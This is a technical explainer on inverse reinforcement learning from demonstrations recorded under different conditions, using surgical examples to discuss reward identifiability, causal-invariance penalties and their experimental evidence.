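# Can demonstrations recorded under different conditions be treated as interventions for learning a shared objective?

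## Learning an objective from demonstrations, and what an intervention is

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an expert's objective from recordings of their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the objective and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on it. IRL is useful when people, such as pilots, drivers and physicians, can pursue an objective far more easily than they can write it down. The usual formulation assumes one expert working in one setting. Many real datasets mix several experts and several settings, and researchers disagree about how an algorithm should handle the mixture.

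Suppose three surgeons remove gallbladders, and their hospital group records every operation. One works in a day clinic and sees mostly young, healthy patients. Another treats emergency patients, whose inflamed tissue tears easily. A third trained abroad and dissects in a different order. The group merges the recordings into one data set and hopes to learn from it, perhaps to score trainees on a simulator. What do the three surgeons have in common that an algorithm could learn?

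An algorithm could imitate the average of the recordings, but the average of three ways of operating may be a way that no surgeon would choose. It could instead copy each surgeon separately and give up on finding what they have in common. *Towards a Surgeon-in-the-Loop Ophthalmic Robotic Apprentice using Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2023) does roughly this for cataract surgery, adapting an imitation-learning agent to the individual surgeon's technique. A more ambitious idea is to treat each batch of recordings as coming from its own condition (a particular surgeon, hospital or patient group), to regard a change of condition as an experiment on a single underlying process, and to look for the objective that stays the same.

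### States, rewards and the maximum-entropy model

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. A state *s* is the situation at one moment, including where the instruments are, how much of the gallbladder is free, and whether anything is bleeding. An action *a* is what the surgeon does next. The dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and they depend on the patient's tissue as much as on the instruments. The case mix is the distribution of starting states. A reward function r(s, a) represents the surgeon's objective by scoring each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions without rewards, from which IRL infers r.

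Surgeons are not perfectly consistent, so a model that allowed only the single best action would fail on the first hesitation. The maximum-entropy model avoids this by making better behaviour more probable without making it certain. In the form that Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) use in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to

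p(s₀) × ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)).

The first two factors describe the patient, and the last describes the surgeon. If the patient factors are equal for two operations with total rewards of 5 and 4, the one with the higher reward occurs about 2.7 times as often. Fitting the model means adjusting r until the operations it generates match the recorded ones in the averages of chosen features, such as blood loss and duration. If the recorded operations have less blood loss on average than the generated ones, fitting increases the penalty on blood loss. The method gets its name because it selects the most random distribution among all those that match these averages.

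A closely related version describes a surgeon who plans ahead. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) writes the policy as π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Kang points out that the two versions are not quite the same. The trajectory formula gives more probability to whole operations that went well, even by luck, whereas a planning surgeon can choose only the action and has to accept how the tissue responds.

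Kang also proves that a model from economics yields the same policy. In that model, the expert adds a private random shock to the value of each option and always takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks have a suitable distribution and are independent across actions and over time, no recording of states and actions can distinguish this expert from one who deliberately varies. So apparent randomness in a surgeon's choices may reflect something that the surgeon responds to but the camera does not record.

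The optimality label, Oₜ, links this model to the causal methods below. It equals 1 when step *t* is expert-level, with probability proportional to exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)). After all rewards are shifted to zero or below, a step with reward −0.1 has a 90% chance of the label and a step with reward −2 has a 14% chance. Nobody records this label during an operation; every step in an expert data set counts as Oₜ = 1. With the label, learning a reward function becomes learning a conditional distribution, P(Oₜ | sₜ, aₜ), and one can then ask whether that distribution stays the same across conditions.

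### Why one expert in one condition does not fix the reward

Suppose an operation has two states, a stable field and a bleeding one, and two actions, careful and quick dissection. The tissue is fragile, so quick dissection always leads to bleeding at the next moment, while careful dissection always leads to a stable field. We set γ to 0.5. The table gives reward functions for two surgeons, one who likes speed and hates bleeding, and another who dislikes haste and does not care about bleeding.

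| State | Action | Next state | Bleeding-averse reward | Haste-averse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Careful | Stable | 0 | 0 |
| Stable | Quick | Bleeding | 1 | −1 |
| Bleeding | Careful | Stable | −4 | 0 |
| Bleeding | Quick | Bleeding | −3 | −1 |

For the bleeding-averse surgeon, quick dissection gains 1 now and brings a penalty of 4 a moment later, which the discount halves to 2, so the net effect is −1. For the haste-averse surgeon, the net effect is also −1, all of it immediate. Both surgeons therefore choose quick dissection about 27% of the time in both states. Although they want quite different things, no number of recordings on this tissue will distinguish the two surgeons.

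The example is a case of potential-based shaping. Pick any function Φ of the state, the potential, and replace the reward by

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where E averages over the possible next states. In the table Φ is 0 for the stable field and 4 for the bleeding one. Over a whole operation the added terms cancel in sequence, leaving only Φ of the starting state, which the surgeon cannot influence. Kang's proof works on the policy directly: shaping raises Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in state *s*, and raising all the options by the same amount leaves the choice between them as it was. The converse holds too. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and Cao and colleagues (2021) for the machine-learning version, with showing that two rewards of the form r(s, a) produce the same policy under the same dynamics and discount only if they differ by such a term.

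A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it under the stated assumptions. A constant Φ adds a constant to every reward and doesn't change behaviour under any dynamics, so "identifiable" here can only mean identifiable up to an added constant. Demonstrations from one surgeon in one condition do not constrain Φ at all.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much wider the ambiguity becomes under other assumptions. If the reward may also depend on the next state, one can move reward between an action's possible outcomes without affecting the demonstrations, as long as the average stays the same. Demonstrations also don't constrain rewards in situations they cannot reach. An expert who never errs reveals less about the reward than one who errs as the model assumes,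 because the frequency of inferior choices shows how inferior they are. That last result depends heavily on the error model, which Skalse and colleagues concede human demonstrations rarely fit exactly.

Either column of the table will do if the learned reward is used only to compute a good policy for the same tissue. The difference between the columns matters once the patient changes. For rewards that depend on the next state, Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned function can be essentially arbitrary wherever the new dynamics differ from the old.

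Econometricians often settle the matter by assuming that the reward of one anchor action is known in every state, typically zero. Kang proves that this determines the rewards of all other actions, and calls the step a normalisation rather than a restriction, which is fair for behaviour under the recorded dynamics. But if careful dissection in the table is anchored at zero, the method returns the haste-averse reward even when the recorded surgeon is bleeding-averse. Recovering the surgeon's actual reward requires knowing the anchor's true value.

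### Interventions, confounders and colliders

Causal inference provides the definition of an experiment needed to treat a change of surgeon or patient as one. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines a structural causal model as a set of variables, a mechanism that sets each variable's value from other variables and from background factors outside the model, and a probability distribution over those background factors. In the surgical example, the case mix sets the starting state, the policy sets the action, the dynamics set the next state, and the reward sets the optimality label.

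An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant, as when a hospital requires the same dissecting instrument for every operation, whatever the surgeon finds. A soft intervention substitutes another rule that still responds to the situation. For example, a new guideline might require surgeons to convert to open surgery whenever blood obscures the view. In principle, a change of surgeon looks like a soft intervention on the policy, and a change of patient group looks like an intervention on the case mix or the dynamics.

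A confounder affects both the action and the outcome. A surgeon may feel through the instrument how stiff the tissue is and choose a technique accordingly, but the result also depends on the stiffness. If the recording omits stiffness, its effect on the result will be attributed to the technique. Bareinboim and colleagues give a clinical example in which the hidden variable is age. Physicians give the better of two treatments only to the oldest fifth of patients. When the example's free parameter is set to 0.1, one of its admissible values, none of those patients recover, against 37.5% of the patients on the worse treatment, so an algorithm without access to age would rank the worse treatment higher. Yet 40% of patients would recover if everyone received the better treatment, against 30% if everyone received the worse one.

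A collider is a variable with two causes, and selecting data by its value makes those causes look related when they are not. Suppose a hospital archives only the operations that went well, and an operation goes well if the patient is easy or the surgeon is skilful. In the archived recordings, the less skilful surgeons will tend to have easier patients, even if skill and patient difficulty are unrelated across all operations.

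A spurious correlation is an association in the data that fails when conditions change. If most of the recordings come from a hospital that uses blue drapes, a learned reward function may score blue drapes highly, and the mistake will show up in a simulator with green ones. For IRL, Ovinnikov and colleagues call a correlation spurious if a reward function that relies on it stops producing good behaviour when the starting states or the dynamics shift.

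### The same objective can produce different behaviour

A conditional distribution is invariant if it stays the same across conditions. Here, either the policy or the objective could be invariant, and the two cases are easy to confuse. If the policy is invariant, π(a | s) stays the same, so surgeons in the same situation act alike. If the objective is invariant, r(s, a) stays the same, and so does P(Oₜ | sₜ, aₜ).

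If the bleeding-averse surgeon has a new patient whose tissue holds under either action, both actions lead to a stable field. Quick dissection now gains 1 with no later loss, so the surgeon chooses it 73% of the time instead of 27%, although the rewards in the surgeon's column are the same. An algorithm that kept only the behaviour common to both patients would discard both the preference for speed and the aversion to bleeding, since neither appears as a fixed habit.

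Surgeons with different objectives can also behave identically. The bleeding-averse and haste-averse surgeons do so on fragile tissue, so identical behaviour does not prove a shared objective. On robust tissue, the haste-averse surgeon stays at 27% and their behaviour differs. A change in case mix alone alters how often each situation appears in the recordings, but not the policy or the objective.

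The definition of an intervention does not resolve one complication in the robust-tissue case. Only the tissue changed, but this changed two of the model's mechanisms, the dynamics and the policy, because a surgeon who knows the tissue plans around it. The expert works out the policy from both the reward and the dynamics, so the policy may change when the dynamics do.

Researchers have drawn at least four conclusions about mixed recordings. Ovinnikov and colleagues treat the differences between experts as interventions and look for a reward function whose relation to the optimality label is invariant across them. A second view is that only changes in the consequences of actions can reveal the objective. Skalse and colleagues point towards this view when they suggest combining data from several decision processes. A third view is that the learner must deal with hidden information first, because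 an expert who sees more than the recording shows will mislead any method that ignores the gap. Bareinboim and colleagues provide the formal tools for this. The last view gives up the assumption that experts share one objective. *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (Li and Burdick, 2017) is an early example, in which each demonstrator has their own baseline reward function.

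## The case for treating differences between experts as interventions

The hospital group's archive shows who performed each operation. Merging the recordings discards that information, which Ovinnikov and colleagues argue for keeping. In their view, all the surgeons pursue the goal of the task, at least in part, and each adds personal preferences. A feature that is associated with expert-level work in every surgeon's recordings probably belongs to the goal, while one that has this association in only one surgeon's recordings is more likely to be a habit. This comparison can be made without running an experiment or listing the ways in which the surgeons differ.

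The idea grew out of work on policies. In *Invariant Policy Optimization*, Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2021) looked for a representation of the situation that would make a single rule for choosing actions optimal in every training domain. Other researchers sought invariant policies for imitating clinicians. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) brought a similar principle to imitation learning more generally in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*. The 2024 paper applies it to the reward function, which Ovinnikov and colleagues believe they were the first to do. This makes sense because the objective can stay the same across patients even when the policy differs.

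### How merging the recordings misleads a learner

The argument starts from a causal graph of one step. The state sₜ and the action aₜ lead to the next state and determine the probability of the optimality label Oₜ. A variable E records the condition, here the surgeon. A latent variable C, which may change along with E, stands for anything the recording omits, such as where the surgeon trained. The graph's main assumption is that, given the state and the action, the label doesn't depend on the surgeon. This means that P(Oₜ | sₜ, aₜ) is invariant across surgeons and that they all share one reward function.

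Merging the data can create an association between the surgeon and the label (expert or generated) that the reward does not explain. Suppose the day-clinic surgeon contributes 40 recordings and always starts freeing the gallbladder from the left. The emergency surgeon contributes 10 and always starts from the right, and both do equally well. Many IRL algorithms compare recorded operations with ones the learner generates. If the learner generates 50, half from each side, then 40 of the 65 left starts come from an expert (62%), against 10 of the 35 right starts (29%). A reward function fitted to the merged data will favour the left only because one surgeon contributed more recordings.

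Ovinnikov and colleagues describe this as a collider problem. They divide the features of a step into causal ones, which determine whether the step is expert-level, and non-causal ones, such as the side of the first cut. In the merged data, the side is correlated with both the surgeon and the label, so a reward function that uses it as an input links the surgeon to the label.

Leaving out the actions can also create an association between the label and the condition. Some algorithms learn from states alone, as from a video that shows the operating field but not the instruments. A dry field after a step on fragile tissue implies that the surgeon dissected carefully. On robust tissue it doesn't, because quick dissection would also have left the field dry. When only the resulting state is visible, knowing which patients the surgeon treats therefore gives information about the action, and so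 about the label. A similar association appears if one assumes that expert-level work itself causes the next state, because the next state is then a collider between the label and the condition.

### Which differences count

Ovinnikov and colleagues allow three sources of variation between conditions. The dynamics may differ, as between fragile and robust tissue. The starting states may differ, as between a day clinic and an emergency department. The experts' preferences may also differ, so that each expert optimises a perturbed version of the reward for the true task goal. The surgeon who trained abroad and dissects in a different order is an example. The paper's experiments focus on preferences, the most ambitious of the three, since it is far from obvious that a change in what a surgeon wants can count as an intervention that leaves the objective unchanged.

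A method can keep the recordings separate without any causal theory. Distributionally robust optimisation, for example, minimises the error on whichever condition the model currently fits worst, so no surgeon is ignored. But the worst-fitting surgeon may be the most eccentric, and the learned reward will then reflect that eccentricity. Ovinnikov and colleagues also cite a result that such methods generalise only within the convex hull of the training conditions, roughly the set of their mixtures. They would therefore help with a new hospital that employs the same kinds of surgeon in different proportions, but not with one whose surgeons work in ways that none of the recordings show. Causal invariance is supposed to do better in the second case.

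### Invariant prediction

The statistical principle comes from Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Take a target Y and a list of possible predictors X. Given all of its direct causes, Y has the same conditional distribution after any intervention on the predictors, provided nobody intervenes on Y itself. In the linear case this means that, for every condition *e*,

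Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ* + εᵉ.

The predictors Xᵉ may have any distribution, but the coefficients γ* and the distribution of the noise εᵉ must stay the same. The noise must also be independent of the direct causes, which are the predictors with non-zero coefficients.

Peters and colleagues use this implication in reverse to search for causes. For each subset of the predictors, they test whether the relation to Y is the same in all conditions, and they report only the variables shared by all the subsets that pass. Suppose that inflammation and age together give an invariant prediction of operating time, and so do inflammation and the day of the week. If no other subset passes, the method reports inflammation alone. In data from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of one gene varied clearly more after interventions than in observational data, but the difference was no longer significant once they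 conditioned on a second gene. The second gene therefore passed as a plausible cause.

The method is cautious. When the variables are jointly Gaussian and the conditions do not differ, every subset passes and the method returns nothing. It also requires little knowledge about the conditions. Peters and colleagues were mainly interested in uncontrolled variation, where nobody designed the interventions or knows which variables they changed, and their confidence statements stay valid even if someone groups the data wrongly. A hospital is in this position, since it can tell its surgeons apart but cannot say how they differ. It only has to know that the differences do not act directly on the target or on any hidden confounders.

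### Invariant risk minimisation

Peters and colleagues choose among predefined variables, but raw data such as images don't come with any. In the standard example, which Ovinnikov and Buhmann repeat, a classifier learns to tell cows from camels by the background of the photograph and fails when the backgrounds change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning the variables together with the predictor, using several data sets with different biases.

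Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation φ of the input and a predictor *w* that uses it. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) restates the definition, under which φ elicits an invariant predictor if a single *w* minimises the error in every condition. A background feature fails this test if cows stand on grass in one data set and on sand in another, because the best way to use the background differs between them.

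Checking the definition directly would mean solving one optimisation problem inside another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix *w* at the number 1, so that it merely multiplies the output of φ, and measure how much the error in each condition would change if *w* moved slightly. With Lᵉ for the error in condition *e*, the learner minimises

Σₑ [ Lᵉ(φ) + λ ‖∇_w Lᵉ(w·φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

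If a larger *w* would reduce the error for one surgeon and a smaller *w* would reduce it for another, the features relate to the label differently in the two sets of recordings, and the penalty is positive. The penalty is zero when changing *w* would not reduce the error for either surgeon. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary error, and λ = 0 gives the usual fit to the merged data.

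According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main generalisation theorem for invariant risk minimisation assumes that the representation and the predictor are both linear and that the training conditions are diverse enough. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of the method can miss the invariance even on very simple problems. Ovinnikov and colleagues use this practical version and suggest a non-linear one as one direction for future work.

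### The penalty for demonstrations

To apply IRM to the surgeons, Ovinnikov and colleagues let each expert be a condition and use the maximum-entropy likelihood as the measure of fit. Write φ(ξ) for the features of a whole operation ξ, such as blood loss and duration, and ψ for their weights, so that the reward of the operation is ψᵀφ(ξ). In the simplest form of the model, the log-probability of an operation is

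log p(ξ) = ψᵀφ(ξ) − log Z(ψ),

where Z(ψ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To obtain the IRM penalty, differentiate with respect to ψ and average over the recordings of expert *e*. The first term gives that expert's average features. The derivative of log Z(ψ) is a standard quantity, the average features of the operations that the model generates. The gradient is therefore the difference between the two, and Proposition 1 of the paper states that the penalty is its squared length:

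Dₑ = ‖ E_e[φ(ξ)] − E_p[φ(ξ)] ‖²,

with E_e for the average over expert *e*'s recordings and E_p for the model's average. The learner then maximises the sum over experts of the average log-likelihood minus λDₑ. (The published equations have a plus sign in front of λ. Inside a maximisation that would reward mismatch, so the subtraction must be what Ovinnikov and colleagues intend.)

Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL already matches the model's averages to those of the merged data. The penalty also encourages the model to match each expert's averages separately. For example, recordings of two surgeons might have two yes-or-no features, whether the surgeon clips the artery before cutting it and whether the dissection starts from the left. The day-clinic surgeon contributes 40 recordings and the emergency surgeon 10, but this time each sometimes starts from the other side.

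| | Clips before cutting | Starts from the left |
|---|---|---|
| Day-clinic surgeon's average | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Emergency surgeon's average | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Model fitted to the merged data | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Gap for the day-clinic surgeon | 0 | 0.12 |
| Gap for the emergency surgeon | 0 | −0.48 |

The penalties are 0.12² ≈ 0.014 for the day-clinic surgeon and 0.48² ≈ 0.230 for the emergency surgeon, for a total of about 0.245. The emergency surgeon accounts for nearly all of the total despite having few recordings, because the penalty gives every expert equal weight regardless of how many recordings they contribute.

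Choosing other weights cannot bring the total to zero. The lowest penalty they can reach is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, when the model starts from the left half the time. To go lower, the learner has to change the features. Shrinking the left-start feature to a tenth of its size divides its gaps by ten and its penalty by a hundred, as long as the model's behaviour stays the same. In practice, the behaviour also changes, because less reward is attached to either side and the model moves towards indifference between them. This is desirable if the side is a matter of taste. The clipping feature has no gap, so shrinking it would not lower the penalty. Deleting every feature would also bring the penalty to zero, but the model would no longer predict that both surgeons clip first, so the likelihood would fall.

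This works because the two surgeons face the same patients. Suppose instead that one treats emergency patients, who lose 200 millilitres of blood on average, and the other treats day-clinic patients, who lose 50, but both surgeons dislike bleeding equally. The formula compares both figures with a single model average, so at least one must be far from it, and the penalty pushes out bleeding as a feature even though both surgeons care about it. Calculating a separate model average for each surgeon's patients would solve the problem, but the printed formula does not do this. The omission is awkward because the method is supposed to allow starting states and dynamics to vary. It seems safest to read Proposition 1 as a method for experts who differ in little besides their preferences.

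The derivation in the appendix raises another doubt. To update the network that produces the features, Ovinnikov and colleagues calculate the gradient of the penalty with respect to the features as if the gap did not depend on the features. The result is proportional to the features. Taken literally, it shrinks clipping and left starts at the same rate whenever there is a gap anywhere, and the likelihood term would then have to restore clipping. The algorithm for small problems refers to this formula. If the code follows it exactly, the penalty works more like a general restraint on the size of the reward than like the selective filter in the example.

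### The version for large problems

Calculating Z(ψ) requires summing over every possible trajectory, which is feasible on a small grid but not for a walking robot. Adversarial IRL avoids the sum by using a classifier, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a policy in training. The policy's reward is the discriminator's score, so it learns to produce steps that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The researcher alternates between training the two and keeps the discriminator's final score as the learned reward function.

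Ovinnikov and colleagues add the IRM penalty to the discriminator's classification error, calculated separately for each expert. Suppose the discriminator relies on left starts. Multiplying its score by a positive number helps to recognise the day-clinic surgeon, but recognising the emergency surgeon would take a negative number, because for that surgeon a left start is a sign that the step is not the expert's. No single multiplier suits both, so the penalty is positive and training pushes the discriminator towards other cues. Proposition 2 of the paper connects this version to the simpler one, but their gradients differ for most of the training and coincide only when the policy already generates trajectories with the probabilities that the model assigns to them.

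### The gridworld experiment

The first test uses a small grid, where the learner can calculate everything exactly. The agent has to get from the bottom left corner to the top right. Ovinnikov and colleagues manipulated the preferences of simulated experts to produce three groups, each taking a different path between those corners. The groups have 40, 10 and 1 trajectories according to the text, but 400, 25 and 3 according to the figure caption. Either way, one group supplies most of the data, like the surgeon who sends in most of the recordings.

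Without the penalty, the learned reward follows the recorded paths too closely and partly fails to produce a sensible policy. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights does not fix this. With the invariance penalty, the reward reflects all three paths, and it improves when λ rises from 0.01 to 0.05. In a second test with five groups of 50 trajectories, all of the experts travel to the right along different routes. A smoothness penalty, which keeps the reward from changing abruptly between similar inputs, gives a cleaner map but misses the general increase towards the right, which the invariance penalty recovers. Since the groups in this test are equal in size, unequal sampling cannot fully explain these results.

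These experiments fit the theory best because the experts actually have different preferences on top of a common goal. But the evidence is only pictures of the reward maps. Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest that the invariant reward would be easier to reuse after someone places obstacles on the grid, but they do not report testing this.

### The simulated robots

The numerical evidence comes from five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator often used for benchmarks: a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper, a running "cheetah" and a humanoid. For each robot, Ovinnikov and colleagues learn a reward function from 10 expert trajectories. They then change the physics and train a new policy from scratch on the learned reward alone. They score the new policy with the simulator's true reward, which the learner never sees.

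Retraining from scratch makes this a demanding test. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) notes that most earlier work evaluated a learned reward using the policy trained alongside it, and shows that such a reward may fail to train a new policy at all. A hospital would face a similar problem if it learned a reward from its surgeons and then used that reward to train or score someone on a simulator with different tissue.

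The table shows the results with AIRL, a common adversarial IRL algorithm, when the robot's body mass changes. Each score is an average over test runs with five random seeds, followed by the spread.

| Robot | Noisy expert | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3168 ± 1716 | 581 ± 1049 | 1194 ± 1583 | 1880 ± 935 |
| Walker | 3565 ± 527 | −3 ± 1 | 3388 ± 1586 | 4163 ± 517 |
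| Hopper | 3120 ± 524 | 78 ± 88 | 3383 ± 234 | 3335 ± 222 |
| Cheetah | 4341 ± 2020 | 2046 ± 461 | 4389 ± 727 | 4478 ± 533 |
| Humanoid | 4774 ± 2064 | 4452 ± 1759 | 1789 ± 1643 | 5108 ± 119 |

The invariance penalty gives large gains over no penalty. For the walker, the plain reward trains a policy that achieves nothing, while the penalised reward trains one that scores above the recorded expert. But the smoothness penalty, which uses no information about experts or causes, achieves most of the same gain for the walker and the cheetah and scores slightly higher for the hopper. Any benefit specific to invariance is therefore the difference between the last two columns. That difference is large for the humanoid, where smoothing does harm, but small compared with the spreads for the other four robots.

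The wider set of results is more favourable. Ovinnikov and colleagues repeat the test with two other adversarial algorithms and with changes to joint range, motor control range and friction, which makes 60 comparisons in all. The invariance penalty has the highest average in 55 of them, which chance alone would be very unlikely to produce, even though the comparisons are not independent. With MEIRL, another of the algorithms, the walker scores 2520 with the invariance penalty and 917 with smoothing after the change in body mass, and the hopper scores 2351 and 1045. Under AIRL, the penalty helps three of the five robots over a wide range of changes in body mass and does no harm to the other two. In a separate spacecraft-landing game, it improves the speed of learning and the final score under altered gravity, wind and turbulence.

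These wins provide little evidence about experts with different preferences, because all the demonstrations for a given robot come from policies that researchers had already trained to maximise its standard reward. Ovinnikov and colleagues created diversity by adding random noise to the policy's action, with a probability of 30% at each moment. In the hospital, this would be like recording one surgeon whose hand slips at random and filing the operations under several names. The noisy copies make different mistakes in pursuit of the same reward. The experiment doesn't clearly contain any of the three admissible sources of variation. The paper also doesn't report how it divided the 10 trajectories among conditions, although the penalty depends on that division. The results do show that the penalty can make a learned reward more robust when the demonstrations are noisy.

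### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The invariance penalty also had an advantage in tuning. Ovinnikov and colleagues tried four non-zero strengths of it, from 0.1 to 100, and two of the smoothness penalty. For each robot, they selected and reported the best-performing strengths. When results vary this much between runs, the best of four attempts will tend to beat the best of two even if the methods are equally good.

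The 2023 paper allows a rough check because it prints the result for every strength of the penalty. In its navigation task, an agent moves towards a target on a plane, and each expert visits a different intermediate goal on the way, so these experts do differ in their aims. Ovinnikov and Buhmann tested two algorithms, four penalty strengths and four training schedules, and report a consistent positive effect. With the best strength chosen for each algorithm and schedule, the penalised version beats the unpenalised one in seven of eight cases. Across all strengths, it does so in only 16 of 32. On this task, the apparent benefit comes from choosing the strength after seeing the results.

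That choice requires a score based on the true reward. A hospital group has no such score and would have to pick λ another way. Ovinnikov and colleagues call this the method's main practical limitation. They note that the right λ depends on how diverse the conditions are, and leave an automatic procedure for choosing it to future work.

The 2023 robot results look stronger. The penalty beats the plain algorithm in all 16 combinations of robot and algorithm. In one of them, the walker scores 4213 with the penalty and 2356 without it. But the learned policy runs under unchanged physics, so the experiment measures imitation rather than reward transfer. The 2024 paper also reports that the penalty has no significant effect on policies trained alongside the discriminator, and that the benefit appears only on retraining. The two papers use different set-ups, so their results don't directly contradict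 each other, but the later finding makes the 2023 gains look sensitive to details.

The papers also differ on what counts as a condition. In 2023 Ovinnikov and Buhmann argued that IRM needs no explicit division into conditions, and that old data from the learner's own policy could supply the variety. This is hard to reconcile with a penalty that compares conditions. If all the data form one group, a well-fitted model already has the best multiplier for that group, and the penalty is close to zero whatever features the model uses. The 2024 algorithm keeps the experts' data separate, as the causal argument requires.

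### Later work

The results for reward functions date from September 2024, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a direct extension by October 2026. Causal invariance remains in use, however. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes similar penalties for policies and value estimates, and the idea has spread to the reward models that score a language model's answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to make the score insensitive to attributes such as answer length. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), the rewards of two human labellers may depend on different, partly overlapping hidden factors, much as surgeons share a goal but have personal preferences. Both reward-model papers concern people's judgements of finished answers, so they do not test whether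 the method recovers an objective from demonstrations.

Research on rewards that transfer to new dynamics has continued without relying on differences in preference. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) gather demonstrations under several dynamics, and their algorithm chooses which of these the expert should perform under next.

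## The case that only changed consequences of actions reveal the objective

The bleeding-averse and haste-averse surgeons behave identically on fragile tissue but differently on robust tissue, because quick dissection has different consequences on robust tissue. Several theorems suggest that a learner can recover a shared reward only when the consequences of actions change, or from experts who discount the future at different rates. Recordings from more surgeons, hospitals or patients would then leave the objective as ambiguous as before if each action still had the same consequences.

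### From one equation to two

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the central theorem. They assume an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises the discounted reward plus a bonus for varying the choice of action. This expert follows the planning policy introduced earlier, π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)). Let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions, which measures how good situation *s* is for the expert. Then

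log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Long enough recordings supply the policy π and the dynamics P, but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function, and that each choice of V corresponds to exactly one reward that would produce the recorded policy. This is the shaping ambiguity again. With *n* situations and *k* actions, there are *nk* reward values to find. The probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, which leaves *n* of the reward values undetermined.

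Now add a second condition with the same reward but different dynamics, a different discount factor, or both. It gives another expression for r, with its own unknown V₂. Setting the two expressions equal eliminates the reward:

V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) − V₂(s) + γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′) = log π₂(a | s) − log π₁(a | s).

Each combination of situation and action gives one such equation. The right-hand sides come from the recordings, and the unknowns are the 2*n* values of V₁ and V₂. Cao and colleagues call the two conditions value-distinguishing if every solution has a constant V₁ or a constant V₂ when the right-hand sides are set to zero. In that case, either no single reward fits both experts or the reward is identifiable up to an added constant.

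In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a test that is easier to run. They put the coefficients of the equations into a matrix and compute its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of situations. The rank can't be higher, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour.

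### A worked example

Suppose a surgeon can work from the left or the right side of the gallbladder. At each moment the surgeon either stays on the current side, which always works, or tries to switch. In condition 1 switching always succeeds. In condition 2 scar tissue blocks half of the attempts. The discount factor is 0.9 in both. With L and R for the two sides, the equations have these coefficients:

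| Side and action | V₁(L) | V₁(R) | V₂(L) | V₂(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Right, stay | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Left, switch | 1 | −0.9 | −0.55 | 0.45 |
| Right, switch | −0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.55 |

Setting the right-hand sides to zero shows what the equations leave undetermined. The two "stay" rows then give V₁ = V₂ on each side. This reduces the "left, switch" row to 0.45 V(L) = 0.45 V(R), so the two sides must have the same value. The last row gives the same condition. Three of the four equations are therefore independent, which is the required 2 × 2 − 1, and only an added constant remains undetermined.

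The next table gives two rewards that condition 1 cannot tell apart.

| Side | Action | Indifferent reward | Deposit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Left | Switch | 0 | −9 |
| Right | Stay | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Switch | 0 | 10 |

The reward in the last column is contrived, but it works like a refundable deposit. The surgeon loses 9 on moving to the right, gains 1 for each further moment there, and gains 10 on leaving. At a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted gains exactly offset the loss, so a surgeon with the deposit reward has no reason to prefer either side and chooses each action half the time, as the indifferent surgeon does.

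In condition 2, the indifferent surgeon behaves as before. The other surgeon now loses 9 for trying to reach the right side, with only a 50% chance of success, and gains 10 for trying to leave it, even if the attempt fails. This surgeon chooses to stay 69% of the time when on the left and 31% of the time when on the right. Solving the four equations with these percentages recovers the deposit reward, up to a constant.

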